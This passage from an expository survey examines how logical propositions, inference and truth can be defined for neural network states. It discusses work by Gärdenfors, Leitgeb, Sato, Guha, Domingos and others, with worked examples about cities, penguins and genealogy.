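Smolensky built the vector for a sentence from vectors for its words. Gärdenfors, in *How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information*, instead started from the whole state of a system, assumed nothing about its parts, and identified a proposition with the change it makes to that state. He also described a version for neural networks and offered it as a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that networks lack constituents. Logicians have since worked out which laws of inference hold in networks read this way. These definitions specify which propositions a state accepts, and some of those may be false.

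### Propositions as changes of state

An information state K is the information the system holds at a given moment. A proposition A is a function that takes K to A(K), the state that results when the system learns A for certain. K accepts A if learning A would change nothing, so that A(K) = K.

A lost traveller might be in Paris, Lyon or Rome, and her state is the set of these cities. Applying "This city is French" reduces the set to {Paris, Lyon}. Applying it again changes nothing, so {Paris, Lyon} accepts the sentence. Applying "This city is a capital" then leaves only Paris.

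Gärdenfors set conditions on which functions on states count as propositions. Learning B and then A must amount to learning a single proposition, their conjunction, and neither order nor repetition may make a difference. One proposition must change nothing, and another, falsity, must take every state to the same absurd state, which for the traveller is the empty set. B follows from A if learning B after A never changes anything. Any two propositions must have a disjunction, the strongest proposition that follows from each. They must also have an equalizer, the weakest proposition after which learning either one has the same effect. The equalizer carries the information that the two are equivalent. "A implies B" is the equalizer of A and "A and B", and "not A" is "A implies falsity".

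A tautology is a proposition that never changes a state. Gärdenfors proved that these postulates yield exactly the tautologies of intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law "A or not A". Classical logic needs one more postulate: the information that A and B are equivalent must be the same as the information that their negations are equivalent.

The traveller's logic is classical if there is a proposition for every set of cities. But it may not be if she can learn only "French", falsity and the proposition that changes nothing. "Not French" is the weakest available proposition that leads to the absurd state when combined with "French", and here only falsity does that. "French or not French" is then equivalent to "French", which removes Rome, so it isn't a tautology. The logic depends on which changes of state are available, not on facts about the cities. Gärdenfors noted that his construction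 uses neither the concept of truth nor possible worlds.

### A network for birds and penguins

In 1991 Christian Balkenius and Gärdenfors applied similar ideas to neural networks, with schemata in place of propositions. A schema is a vector that gives a minimum activation for each unit, and a network state represents the schema if every unit reaches its minimum. When units can only be on or off, a schema is a set of units that must be on. The conjunction of two schemata takes the larger minimum for each unit, so for on/off units it is the union of the two sets.

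To find out what the network infers from A, one turns on A's units, keeps them on and lets activation spread until nothing changes. If B's units are on in the resulting stable state, then "if A, normally B" holds in the network.

Suppose a network has three units labeled "penguin", "bird" and "flies". A unit turns on if the input turns it on directly or if its weighted inputs from other units add up to at least 1. The connections from "penguin" to "bird" and from "bird" to "flies" have weight 1, and the connection from "penguin" to "flies" has weight −2.

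| Units turned on at the start | Total input to "flies" | Stable state |
|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | bird, flies |
| bird, penguin | 1 − 2 = −1 | bird, penguin |
| penguin (which turns on bird) | 1 − 2 = −1 | bird, penguin |

The network infers "flies" from "bird", but not from "bird" and "penguin" together. Its inference relation is therefore nonmonotonic, meaning that an added premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. The relation is also not transitive, because "if penguin, normally bird" and "if bird, normally flies" both hold in the network, but "if penguin, normally flies" does not.

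The network only fails to infer that penguins can fly, which is weaker than inferring that they can't. Gärdenfors defined a complement for schemata, which for on/off units swaps on and off, but he warned that an inactive unit indicates only a lack of positive information. In this network, the complement of "flies" is the schema that requires "penguin" and "bird", and a state can represent it while "flies" is also on.

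His disjunction is odder still. It takes the smaller minimum for each unit, so "penguin or flies" requires no units, and every state represents it, including the state for an animal that is neither a penguin nor able to fly. The operation makes more sense for schemata that overlap. If "robin" and "wren" both include units for feathers and wings, their disjunction is the part they share, and Gärdenfors suggested reading it as a generalisation from the two cases. For on/off units, these operations obey all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not" in classical logic, so obeying those laws is evidently not enough to make an operation mean "or".

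### The laws of settling, and what learning changes

*What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, by Kisby, Blanco and Moss, summarises a result that the logician Hannes Leitgeb published in 2001. The result identifies the laws that conditionals obey in networks with on/off units and no loops, like the one for penguins. One law is that "if A, normally A" always holds. Another is that if the network infers B from A, then adding B to the premises does not change the conclusions. So adding "flies" to "bird" changes nothing, but adding "penguin" can, because the network does not infer "penguin" from "bird". A third law is that if the network infers B from A, C from B and A from C, then all three have the same conclusions.

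Leitgeb proved that these laws are sound, meaning that they hold in every network of this type, and complete, meaning that any law that holds in all such networks follows from them. Because the laws are complete, someone who writes down a consistent set of conditionals can build a network that obeys them. Leitgeb extended the result to other laws and architectures in 2003, and Blutner (2004) also studied the link between activation and conditional belief. Leitgeb later generalised from networks to interpreted dynamical systems, in which a map assigns formulas to the states of a system that changes over time.

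The restriction to networks without loops matters because, in a network with loops, two propositions can be inferred from each other and still lead to different conclusions. Gärdenfors described a network in which units A and B strongly excite each other, A also excites C, B also excites D, and C and D inhibit each other. If A comes on first, C comes on before D and keeps it off. If B comes on first, D keeps C off. The network therefore infers B from A and A from B, but it infers C only from A and D only from B. This happens when units simply add up their inputs. Balkenius and Gärdenfors did not find the failure in simulations of units that combine inputs more as real neurons do.

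These laws all apply to networks with fixed weights. Kisby and colleagues extended the approach to a simple form of learning, Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two units whenever both are on. They studied the effect of repeating the same input until further repetition no longer changes the network's inferences. Their theorem requires on/off units, no loops and a direct connection from each unit to every unit in later layers, and the penguin network meets these conditions.

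Suppose the trainer presents "bird" twice, and each presentation adds 1 to the weight of any connection between active units. "Bird" turns on "flies", so the two presentations raise the weight between them from 1 to 3. If "penguin" now comes on, it turns on "bird", and "flies" receives 3 − 2 = 1, which is enough to turn it on. The trainer has presented only "bird", but the network now infers that penguins fly. Training on "penguin" would reinforce the error, because "penguin" and "flies" are now on together and Hebb's rule never lowers a weight.

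The theorem predicts this from the network as it was before training. Let A be the training input and B a later one. The prediction uses the units in A's stable state that lie on a path of connections from the units shared by the stable states for A and B. Here the only shared unit is "bird", so the units used are "bird" and "flies". When these are added to B's input, the original network settles into the same state that the trained network reaches from B alone.

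Kisby and colleagues turned the theorem into axioms that translate any formula about what holds after learning into one about the untrained network. They checked the main proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The axioms are complete for learning if the underlying logic of activation and connection paths has a complete set of axioms. Whether the set they list for that logic is complete is an open question, as is whether the work can be extended to backpropagation, which developers use to train language models.

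### From acceptance to truth

Kisby and colleagues also define when a formula is true in a network. Each simple formula has a fixed set of units. The set for "not φ" contains every unit outside the set for φ, the set for "φ and ψ" contains the units that the sets for φ and ψ share, and a formula is true in the network if its set contains every unit. The definition is recursive, like Tarski's, but its clauses refer only to units, not to things such as birds. The clauses also differ from Gärdenfors's operations. On his account "bird and penguin" requires both units, whereas here the sets for "bird" and "penguin" share no units, so the set for their conjunction is empty.

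If every bird lost the ability to fly tomorrow, "if bird, normally flies" would still hold in the original network, because its weights would be the same. "If penguin, normally flies" holds in the trained network although no penguin flies. Holding in a network is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a conditional to be true.

The traveller's state can accept a falsehood in the same way. If she is in Rome and someone tells her that the city is French, her state becomes {Paris, Lyon}, which accepts "French". Acceptance also does not follow Tarski's clauses for "not" and "or". The state {Lyon, Rome} accepts "French or a capital" without accepting either half, and {Paris, Lyon, Rome} accepts neither "French" nor "not French".

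We could repair this by choosing one complete and correct state and calling a proposition true if that state accepts it. For a traveller in Rome, this state is {Rome}. A state containing a single city accepts a disjunction only if it accepts one of the disjuncts, and it always accepts exactly one of A and "not A", so the usual clauses for truth hold again. But choosing {Rome} means specifying where the traveller is, and nothing about her possible states or the changes between them determines that.

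The base clauses for the penguin network also have to connect units with animals. One such clause could be that an animal satisfies the unit "bird" if and only if it is a bird. An animal then satisfies a state if it satisfies every unit that is on. A state with "bird" and "flies" on works like the formula "x is a bird and x flies", and something has to determine which animal x is. In a network that classifies photographs, x could be the animal in front of the camera.

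We also have to decide what an inactive unit contributes to the proposition. If it contributes nothing, as Gärdenfors suggested, then a state in which only the "bird" unit is active is true of a sparrow. If it means that the property is absent, the same state is false of a sparrow, because the "flies" unit is inactive and sparrows fly.

Finally, the conditionals need truth conditions, and not every reading of "normally" is suitable. Suppose "if bird, normally flies" is true if and only if most birds fly. In a population of ten birds where six fly, six sing and only two do both, most birds fly and most birds sing, but it is false that most do both. A network that infers "flies" and "sings" from "bird" has both units on in its stable state, so it also infers the conjunction. On this reading, the network can go from two true conditionals to a false one while obeying all of Leitgeb's laws. The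 laws are sound as a description of networks, but whether they preserve truth depends on facts about birds and on what "normally" means.

### Neurons as reasons

A more recent method uses data to relate a network's states to the world. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) choose a finite set of situations in which someone might use the network and call them possible worlds. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, each world is an image together with its correct label. A proposition is the set of worlds at which it is true, so "the image depicts a 3" is the set of images labelled 3. They assign each neuron a reasons vector, which lists the neuron's activation at every world.

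They then treat the neuron as a reason for or against propositions. Start with a probability for each world, multiply it by e to the power of the neuron's activation at that world, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Worlds at which the neuron is very active become more probable. The strength with which the neuron counts in favour of a proposition A is

½ log (new odds of A / old odds of A),

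where the odds of A are the probability of A divided by the probability of "not A". A negative strength means that the neuron counts against A. To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add up their vectors.

Suppose four images are equally probable and two of them depict a 3. A neuron with activation 1 on the 3s and −1 on the other two images raises the odds of "the image depicts a 3" from 1 to e², so its strength for that proposition is 1. A second neuron that differs only in having activation 1 on a third image, which depicts an 8, raises the odds to only about 1.76, so its strength is about 0.28. One neuron can also count in favour of several propositions at once, which suits networks whose neurons each help represent many things.

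Hornischer and Leitgeb also mention a simpler reading, on which a neuron represents the set of worlds where its activation is positive. The second neuron then represents the proposition that the image is a 3 or that particular 8. Because this proposition is true at exactly the worlds where the neuron is positive, the neuron's activation can never be a mistake. If activations are instead read as strengths, the second neuron counts in favour of "the image depicts a 3", and its activation of 1 on the 8 is a mistake by that standard.

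To test whether the strengths reflect how a network works, Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a small image classifier to more than 99 per cent accuracy and computed strengths from 1,024 test images. In the last layer, the neuron for each digit counted strongly in favour of that digit and the others counted against it. For each digit, they then picked the 20 neurons in an earlier layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations in the opposite direction while the network processed images of that digit. For every digit except 1, the network no longer classified any of the images correctly. Steering the network towards a chosen digit was harder and worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

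In a small language model, altering ten entries of the last layer's activation vector reversed its classification of a film review as positive or negative in about 98 per cent of cases. Because there are only two possible classifications, pushing the model away from one is much the same as pushing it towards the other, so this test resembles the easier of the digit tests.

These interventions test what Hornischer and Leitgeb call faithfulness, the match between an interpretation and the network. Correctness, in their terms, is the match between the interpretation and reality. To test correctness, they checked whether images of the same digit produce similar activations. The images formed clear clusters by digit in the later layer but not in the first. This is evidence that the later layer separates the images roughly as people do, but it does not determine which property the layer responds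 to, because a proposition is only a set of samples. If all the 3s in the sample leaned left, "the image depicts a 3" and "the image depicts a 3 that leans left" would be the same proposition.

### When a network encodes a knowledge base

Each of these proposals depends on a map from network states to something with a truth value. In *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) base a general definition on this map. They wanted the definition to cover most existing ways of building logical knowledge into networks. A knowledge base is a set of sentences. An interpretation determines which sentences are true, and a model of the knowledge base is an interpretation that makes all of its sentences true.

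The definition has three steps.

1. An encoding function assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network.
2. Take the states that the network settles into, keeps returning to or approaches in the long run, and combine their sets, by union or by intersection. The result is the network's set of interpretations.
3. The network is a neural model of the knowledge base if this set is not empty and contains only models of the knowledge base. It is a semantic encoding if, in addition, a sentence follows from the knowledge base exactly when it is true on every interpretation in the set.

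Their introductory example has units for three sentences, which we can read as "it is raining", "the sprinkler is on" and "the ground is wet". The weights always turn the rain unit on and the sprinkler unit off, and either of these units, when on, turns on the wet-ground unit. From any starting state, the network therefore settles with the rain and wet-ground units on and the sprinkler unit off. If each unit stands for its sentence, this state is the only model of a knowledge base with two rules, "the ground is wet if it is raining" and "the ground is wet if the sprinkler is on", and one fact, "it is raining". (In this type of logic, a sentence is false unless some rule or fact supports it.) The network encodes the knowledge base, but it would settle into the same state even if it were not raining.

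The definition is trivial because it places no limits on the encoding function. For any knowledge base whose models form a nonempty set, we can assign that entire set to every state of the network. Whichever states the network ends up in, the union and the intersection of their assigned sets are both that same set, so the network is a semantic encoding of the knowledge base. The rain network therefore encodes "some French city is not a capital" under one such map and "every French city is a capital" under another. We can establish both without looking at the network's weights, because all the information is in the map. Odense and d'Avila Garcez make this point for networks with one stable state, and they compare it with Hilary Putnam's argument that one can match the states of any physical system with those of any abstract machine.

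They therefore expect users of the definition to restrict the maps. The most common restriction gives each atom, the simplest kind of sentence, its own unit, whose activation determines the atom's truth value. This rules out the trick with the French cities, because the rain network has no units for cities. It also rules out much of what people want to encode. A knowledge base about infinitely many objects can have infinitely many atoms, and no network has that many units.

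However, the restriction does not determine which unit represents which atom. If we swap "it is raining" and "the sprinkler is on", the network encodes a knowledge base with the same two rules and the fact that the sprinkler is on. A user may also read an active unit as "false". Taken literally, the definition even permits mapping every activation to "true", in which case any network encodes the conjunction of all its atoms.

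Exchanged labels can cause trouble in practice. Odense and d'Avila Garcez cite research on "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network trained with background knowledge becomes accurate while using its concepts in unintended ways. A network that learns to predict wet ground from photographs using the two rules could use its rain unit for sprinklers and its sprinkler unit for rain. Its predictions would be just as good, because the rules treat rain and sprinklers alike.

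A looser restriction allows distributed atoms. Some units then indicate which atoms the state is about, and others give their truth values. In one example, two on/off units pick out one of four objects, and two more indicate whether each of two predicates applies to it. Four units therefore cover eight atoms, one object at a time, and the intersection over the four stable states gives a single interpretation. Units with real-valued activations can pick out infinitely many objects. Like Tarski's clauses, this arrangement separates the object from the predicate, but the designer stipulates which pattern stands for which object. The restriction allows all 24 ways of matching the four patterns with the four objects.

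Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest two other conditions. Continuity would require that small changes in a network's state change the interpretation only slightly, and monotonicity would require that truth values never fall as the network updates. These conditions alone do not exclude the trivial map, because a map that assigns the same set to every state satisfies both. Combined with a restriction on atoms, they could exclude maps that assign unrelated interpretations to similar states. They still could not exclude a map that swaps rain and sprinkler, because the swap preserves all the structure these conditions constrain.

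When the framework is applied to ordinary classification, it uses facts from outside the network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez name every image in a data set and treat every label as a predicate, so the training data become a list of sentences such as "image 12 is a 3". Each name refers to its own image by definition. Training brings the network closer to being a neural model of the list, and the network's accuracy measures how close it is. If the network swapped 3s and 8s, the error would now be obvious because its outputs would not match the labels. The labels would not expose a swap in the units between input and output, such as the one between rain and sprinkler, unless someone labeled those units too.

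## First-order truth computed with vectors and tensors

*Embedding Tarskian Semantics in Vector Spaces* (Sato, 2017) starts from sentences, whereas Odense and d'Avila Garcez started from the states of a network and looked for the sentences they encode. Sato takes first-order logic, the language of names, predicates, connectives and quantifiers that Tarski's clauses cover, and turns each clause into arithmetic on arrays of zeros and ones. The truth-bearers are still formulas, and the vectors represent the objects that the formulas are about. For a finite domain, the arithmetic gives every sentence the same truth value as Tarski's definition. The match is only approximate in trained networks, which use shorter vectors with fractional entries.

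### Three cities in arithmetic

Sato represents each object as a one-hot vector, also called a local representation. For example, Paris is (1, 0, 0), Lyon is (0, 1, 0) and Rome is (0, 0, 1). A predicate is a vector with a 1 for each object it applies to and a 0 for the others, so "French" is (1, 1, 0) and "Capital" is (1, 0, 1). A relation between two objects is a matrix, and a relation among k objects is a tensor (an array of numbers) with k indices. To evaluate "Lyon is French", we multiply the vectors for "French" and Lyon entry by entry and add the products, which gives 1, meaning true.

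Four clauses cover the rest of the language.

1. The value of ¬F is 1 minus the value of F.
2. The value of F ∧ G is the product of their values.
3. The value of F ∨ G ("F or G") is the sum of their values, capped at 1.
4. The value of ∃x F is the sum of the values that F takes for each object in place of x, capped at 1.

"Everything is F" needs no clause of its own because it means that nothing is not F.

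The vector for ¬Capital(x) is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying it entry by entry with the vector for French(x) gives (0, 1, 0), the last column of the satisfaction table for the three cities. The entries sum to 1, so "something is French and not a capital" is true. Without the cap, the sum would count the cities that satisfy the formula, like the activity of Smolensky's product unit. For "something is French", the count is 2, and the cap reduces it to the truth value 1.

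For the relation "in the same country as", the rows for Paris and Lyon are both (1, 1, 0) and the row for Rome is (0, 0, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the vector for "Capital" gives (1, 1, 1), so each city shares a country with exactly one capital. Since no entry is 0, "every city is in the same country as some capital" is true. Reversing the quantifiers gives "some capital is in the same country as every city". To evaluate that sentence, we first multiply the entries within each column. Every column contains a 0, so all three products are 0 and the sentence is false.

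All of this takes the zeros and ones as given. The vector (1, 0, 1) only lists the capitals, as the clause "is Paris or Rome" does, unless a user stipulates that an entry is 1 if and only if the corresponding city is a capital. With that stipulation, the arithmetic implies the same T-sentences as Tarski's clauses, but the base clauses again come from English.

### Why quantifiers were the obstacle

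Grefenstette had already computed truth with vectors and tensors for sentences without quantifiers in *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (2013). He wanted to add logic to the word vectors that linguists compute from the contexts where words occur. In his system, "true" is the vector (1, 0) and "false" is (0, 1). A predicate is a matrix that turns an object's vector into one of these two. "Not" is the matrix that swaps the two, and "and", "or" and "if" are tensors with three indices.

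Quantifiers caused two difficulties. First, a predicate in this system immediately returns a truth value, which carries no record of the object it came from. Evaluating "something is French and not a capital" requires that record. Second, every operation in the system is linear in each of its inputs, so the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. "Something belongs to this set" is true, written (1, 0), for the set containing only Paris and for the set containing only Lyon. For the set containing both, a linear operation would have to return (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0), which is not a truth value.

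Grefenstette therefore described a second system, in which a predicate takes a set of objects and returns the members to which it applies. This system can evaluate "all Greeks are human" with a nonlinear test, but it can't handle one quantifier inside another, and he left unifying the two systems to future work. Sato unified them by keeping the whole column of values while a variable is free and by allowing one nonlinear operation, the cap. His procedure moves all quantifiers to the front of the sentence and works outwards from the innermost one. Each step replaces a quantified part with a new tensor that has no index for the quantified variable. A neural network can compute the cap with a unit that turns negative sums into zero, because capping a positive number x at 1 gives 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

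The same arithmetic can go beyond first-order logic, which cannot define "ancestor" in terms of "parent". In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) put 1,727 parent–child links among 1,972 biblical figures in a matrix. They started with parents as the only ancestors, then repeatedly multiplied the ancestor matrix by the parent matrix and added the new pairs until nothing changed. After 74 rounds they had 33,945 ancestor–descendant pairs.

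They then confirmed that every parent was an ancestor, that another round would add no pairs and that nobody was their own ancestor. These checks would not have caught surplus pairs. If someone lined up all 1,972 people with parents ahead of their children, and counted everyone ahead of a person as that person's ancestor, the result would pass all three checks. The method itself prevents surplus pairs because it adds a pair only when a chain of parents connects the two people.

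### Predicates as directions

Learning programs produce vectors called embeddings, in which similar objects tend to lie close together. Unlike one-hot vectors, embeddings can therefore represent Paris as more like Lyon than like a penguin. Guha (2015), in *Towards A Model Theory for Distributed Representations*, used embeddings as the starting point for a semantics. Each name denotes a point in N-dimensional space, and each two-place predicate has an arrow of length 1 in some or all of those dimensions. P(a, b) is true if and only if the arrow from a to b, measured only in P's dimensions, points in the same direction as P's arrow. The clauses for connectives and quantifiers are Tarski's.

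This base clause makes every relation transitive, whatever the predicate means, because if the arrows from a to b and from b to c both point in P's direction, so does the arrow from a to c. No relation can hold in both directions, because the arrow from b to a points opposite to the arrow from a to b, so "in the same country as" cannot be represented. Nothing can stand in a relation to itself either, because an arrow of length zero has no direction.

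Guha's clause cannot exactly represent even some transitive, one-way relations. Adam is an ancestor of his sons Cain and Seth, so both lie on the line that runs from Adam in the direction of "ancestor". Neither son is an ancestor of the other, so they must occupy the same position on it. The vector from Cain to his son Enoch is then also the vector from Seth to Enoch, which makes Seth an ancestor of his nephew. The relations that the clause can represent exactly, such as "is taller than", are those that divide the objects into separate groups and rank the members of each group, with ties allowed.

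In a footnote, Guha gives a different reason for using only some of the dimensions. He says that if a predicate used all N, then P(A, B) and P(A, C) would force B and C to be equal. His definition does not imply this, since B and C could lie in the same direction from A at different distances, as two people of different heights do when both are taller than A. B and C would have to coincide only if neither P(B, C) nor P(C, B) held, as with Cain and Seth.

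The footnote is correct if the difference between the points must match a fixed vector in length as well as direction. Guha uses this stricter condition, with a margin of error, when he turns a list of facts into equations for the points. TransE, a widely used method for learning embeddings, is based on the same idea. It learns vectors such that the first object's vector plus the relation's vector approximately equals the second object's vector.

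With a fixed arrow v, two steps add up to 2v, so a relation that holds from a to b and from b to c never holds from a to c. Symmetry is still impossible, because −v is not v. If P uses all the dimensions and distinct objects have distinct points, each object has at most one partner. If P uses fewer dimensions, Cain and Seth can share a position for "parent of" and differ in the other dimensions. But then Seth counts as a parent of Enoch, because Cain is one and they share that position.

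| Relation | If only direction counts | If the difference is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| capital of | can be exact | can be exact |
| is a city in (a country) | can be exact | can be exact |
| is taller than | can be exact | wrong for any three people of different heights |
| parent of | wrong for any grandparent | wrong for any uncle or aunt |
| ancestor of | wrong for Adam's family | wrong for any grandparent |
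| in the same country as | wrong for any two cities in one country | wrong for any two cities in one country |

Allowing a margin of error makes it possible to represent some symmetric relations but not others. Suppose P(a, b) is true exactly when the difference d between a and b is less than a distance δ from v. If P holds in both directions, d − v and −d − v are both shorter than δ. Their average is −v, so v is also shorter than δ. A difference of zero is then within the margin, so every object stands in the relation to itself. This is acceptable for "in the same country as", which a program could represent by placing each country's cities in a tight cluster far from all the others. It does not work for "married to", because no one is married to themselves.

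More training cannot correct these errors, since no arrangement of the points avoids them. They also affect which sentences follow from a set of facts. A sentence follows if it is true in every model of the facts. Guha observes that each of his models is a model in Tarski's sense, so every valid proof remains valid. However, many of Tarski's models have no counterpart among his. Under the exact version of either condition, the facts that Anna is married to Ben and Ben to Anna have no model, so every sentence follows from them.

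The problem comes from representing a relation by a single vector. Using a matrix for each relation avoids this, as Sato's matrix for "in the same country as" shows, but in his scheme each matrix needs a row and a column for every object.

### Shorter vectors

FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts from the former online database Freebase, has 14,541 entities and 237 types of relation. A full matrix for one relation would have more than 211 million entries, almost all of them zero. *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) describes how to do the same calculations with shorter vectors. Each object gets a random unit vector, and a set's vector is the sum of its members' vectors. To test whether an object belongs to the set, we take the dot product of the two vectors. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the result is close to 1 for members and close to 0 for other objects,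 and a threshold of ½ separates them. For relations, Domingos adds up the tensor products of the related pairs, as Smolensky did with fillers and roles.

The typical error for a set of n objects in D dimensions is the square root of n/D. With 16 objects and 256 dimensions, it is 0.25. The threshold of 0.5 is then two typical errors above 0, and about 2 per cent of objects outside the set are wrongly counted as members. With 1,024 dimensions, only about 3 in 100,000 are.

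Quantifiers magnify this small chance of error. In a domain of 14,541 objects, the chance that at least one outsider passes the threshold is more than one in three, and one is enough to make "something other than these sixteen belongs to the set" come out true. Domingos suggests applying the threshold after every inference to remove accumulated noise. That stops small errors from growing, but an outsider that has passed the threshold enters the next inference as a full member.

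Learned vectors add another kind of error, because training is meant to place similar objects close together. Suppose Paris is (1, 0, 0), Lyon is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and Rome is (0, 0, 1). The set of capitals is Paris plus Rome, or (1, 0, 1), and its dot product with Lyon is 0.6. Domingos describes this as similar objects "borrowing" inferences from each other. Borrowing from Paris is useful for applying French law to Lyon, but harmful when it makes Lyon count as a capital. "Lyon is not a capital" now has the value 0.4, and so does "something is French and not a capital". Both statements are true, but a threshold of ½ makes them false. Smolensky's unbinding vectors could remove the overlap exactly for these three cities, but they require the objects' vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible for thousands of objects in a few hundred dimensions.

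Domingos proposes to control the borrowing with a temperature T, passing each result x through the function 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)). He says that at T = 0 only identical objects count as similar, which makes the reasoning purely deductive. The formula as written does not do this, because it sends every positive x to 1 as T approaches 0. Lyon's 0.6 becomes 1, and Lyon counts fully as a capital. The method needs a threshold above the similarity of any two distinct objects. Even with one, it guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the stored facts, some of which may be false.

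### Clauses as training targets

Logic Tensor Networks allow truth values between 0 and 1 and include the logical clauses in training. In the first version, *Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016), each name denotes a learned vector of features, and each predicate is a small neural network that returns a number from 0 to 1. Negation is again 1 minus the value. For "or", the designer can choose among several rules, including the larger of the two values, their sum minus their product, and Sato's capped sum.

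These rules agree on zeros and ones but not on fractions. If A is 0.5, "A or not A" is 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the rule. Only the capped sum always gives this classical law the value 1, and only the larger-value rule always gives "A or A" the same value as A. Sato's way of combining clauses has a similar problem. If A and B are both 0.5, "A or B" is 1, but the equivalent "not (not A and not B)" is 0.75. His procedure rewrites formulas into equivalent ones before evaluating them, so the result could depend on the rewriting when the values are fractions.

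It is also unclear what the fractions measure. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez call them confidence in the truth of a formula. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) write both of confidence and of partially true formulas in *Logic Tensor Networks*, the full account of the method. If the values are confidence in the sense of probability, no rule that computes the value of a conjunction from the values of its parts alone can be right. Suppose a traveller thinks it equally likely that she is in Paris, Lyon or Rome. Her confidence is 2/3 that the city is French, 2/3 that it is a capital and 2/3 that it is not Rome. Her confidence that it is French and a capital should be 1/3, since only Paris is both, but her confidence that it is French and not Rome should be 2/3. The rule has to give both conjunctions the same value, because their parts have the same values.

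A truth definition usually starts with an interpretation and determines which sentences are true, but training starts with sentences that are supposed to be true and adjusts the vectors and predicates to make the sentences score as highly as possible. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez tried this on 14 imaginary people. The program received facts about who smoked and who was friends with whom, and for eight people it also received facts about who had cancer. It then received general rules, such as that friendship is symmetric, that smokers' friends smoke and that smoking causes cancer. It predicted cancer for the two smokers among the other six people, as the rules require. The rule that smoking causes cancer scored 77 per cent, because two of the smokers in the data did not have cancer, and every other rule scored above 90 per cent.

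One of those other rules, "smokers' friends smoke", also conflicts with the data. Person a smokes and has a friend, b, who does not, so the rule is false on Tarski's definition. It can still get its high score because the program averages over cases, as does the formula that *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses for "every".

The 2026 formula scores a rule by taking each case's shortfall from 1, raising it to a power p, averaging the results, taking the p-th root and subtracting it from 1. If a rule holds completely for 99 objects and fails completely for one, it scores 0.9 at p = 2. The matching formula for "Something is F" gives only 0.1 when exactly one of the hundred objects is F. Raising p to 20 brings the scores to about 0.2 and 0.8, but they reach Tarski's 0 and 1 only as p goes to infinity. Designers accept the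 discrepancy because an average responds to every case, whereas a capped sum stops changing once it reaches 1, which leaves the training program nothing to improve.

In the version by Badreddine and colleagues, a variable stands for a finite list of examples, so "every person" means every person on the list, and a person listed twice counts twice in an average. They also distinguish a high score from logical consequence, because a trained network is only one interpretation that fits the rules and a consequence must hold in every such interpretation. To test for consequence, they search for an interpretation that satisfies the rules but makes the sentence false, a method called refutation. They give an example in which refutation captures consequence better than querying the trained network.

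### How accurate learned relations are

After the genealogy, Shah and Zadrozny trained 64-entry vectors for 489 capitals, countries and regions, with one matrix for "is the capital of" and another for "is located in". No training fact linked a capital to a continent. To find Tokyo's continent, they multiplied its vector by the two matrices in turn. This is the learned counterpart of Sato's clause for "there is a country y such that Tokyo is the capital of y and y is located in z". The method gave the right continent for all seven cities they report. These relations are easy cases because each capital has only one country and each country only one region.

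For the harder FB15k-237 dataset, Shah and Zadrozny gave each entity a vector of 256 entries and built each relation's matrix by adding tensor products, as Domingos proposes. The program then ranked all 14,541 entities as answers to questions about facts missing from the training data, and put the right entity first 22 per cent of the time. The average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank was 0.31, compared with about 0.29 for TransE and 0.48 for the best recent method they cite. Missing facts need not follow from known ones, so these scores reflect both logical accuracy and successful guessing.

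In a second test, which comes closer to logic, Shah and Zadrozny chose 1,000 cases in which two known links lead from a to b and from b to c. They removed the direct link from a to c and multiplied the two learned matrices to look for c. The program ranked c first in 24 per cent of cases and among the top ten in 52 per cent. With one-hot vectors, the product would have given c the value 1 every time, because both links were in the data. It would also have given 1 to any other entity at the end of a similar path, and the test can count such an entity as a wrong answer even though the two links do lead to it. The shortfall therefore comes partly from the scoring and partly from the compression, and the published figures do not separate them.

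A ranking also doesn't separate true answers from false ones. "Which city is the capital of France?" has one true answer and "Which countries border France?" has several, so the third-ranked entity is a false answer to the first question but may be a true answer to the second. Turning the scores into truth values would require a threshold for each relation, and someone would have to set it using statements whose truth they already knew.

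## Learned codes and neurons described by the things they pick out

The designer of a small artificial world knows which sentences are true in each of its situations. If a network learns a code for such a world, a researcher can check a proposed truth condition against each situation. The same check works for codes that networks invent, and for single neurons, as long as someone has labeled the inputs.

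### Sentences as records of situations

Frank's *Sentence Comprehension as the Construction of a Situational Representation* (2005) describes a world with two characters, Bob and Jilly, and 14 basic events, such as "Bob is outside" and "Jilly is tired". Some combinations of events never occur, because the two play soccer only outdoors and can play only one game at a time. Frank generated 250 situations that obey these rules and gave each event a vector with 250 entries, one per situation. An entry is 1 if the event occurs in that situation and 0 if it doesn't.

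Suppose there were only five situations. If Bob is outside in the first, second and fourth, the vector for "Bob is outside" is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). If he is tired in the second and third, the vector for "Bob is tired" is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Frank computes "not" by subtraction and "and" by multiplication, as Sato later did, but with one entry per situation instead of one per object. The vector for "Bob is outside and tired" is therefore (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Frank's vectors also give probabilities. Bob is tired in one of the three situations where he is outside, so the probability that he is tired given that he is outside is 1/3.

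Each vector is a truth condition restricted to the sampled situations, so sentences that are true in the same sampled situations have the same vector, even if their meanings differ. For example, Bob and Jilly always play soccer together, so "Bob plays soccer" and "Jilly plays soccer" describe a single event.

Frank wanted vectors whose length did not depend on the size of the sample, so he used a learning program to compress the 250 entries to 150 numbers between 0 and 1. He kept the same rules for "not" and "and", although they break some classical laws when applied to fractions, as the rules in Logic Tensor Networks do. For "and", he preferred multiplying the two entries to taking the smaller one, because multiplying guarantees that the probabilities of an event and its negation, given anything else, add up to 1. He called the results belief values because the compressed vectors only estimate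 probabilities.

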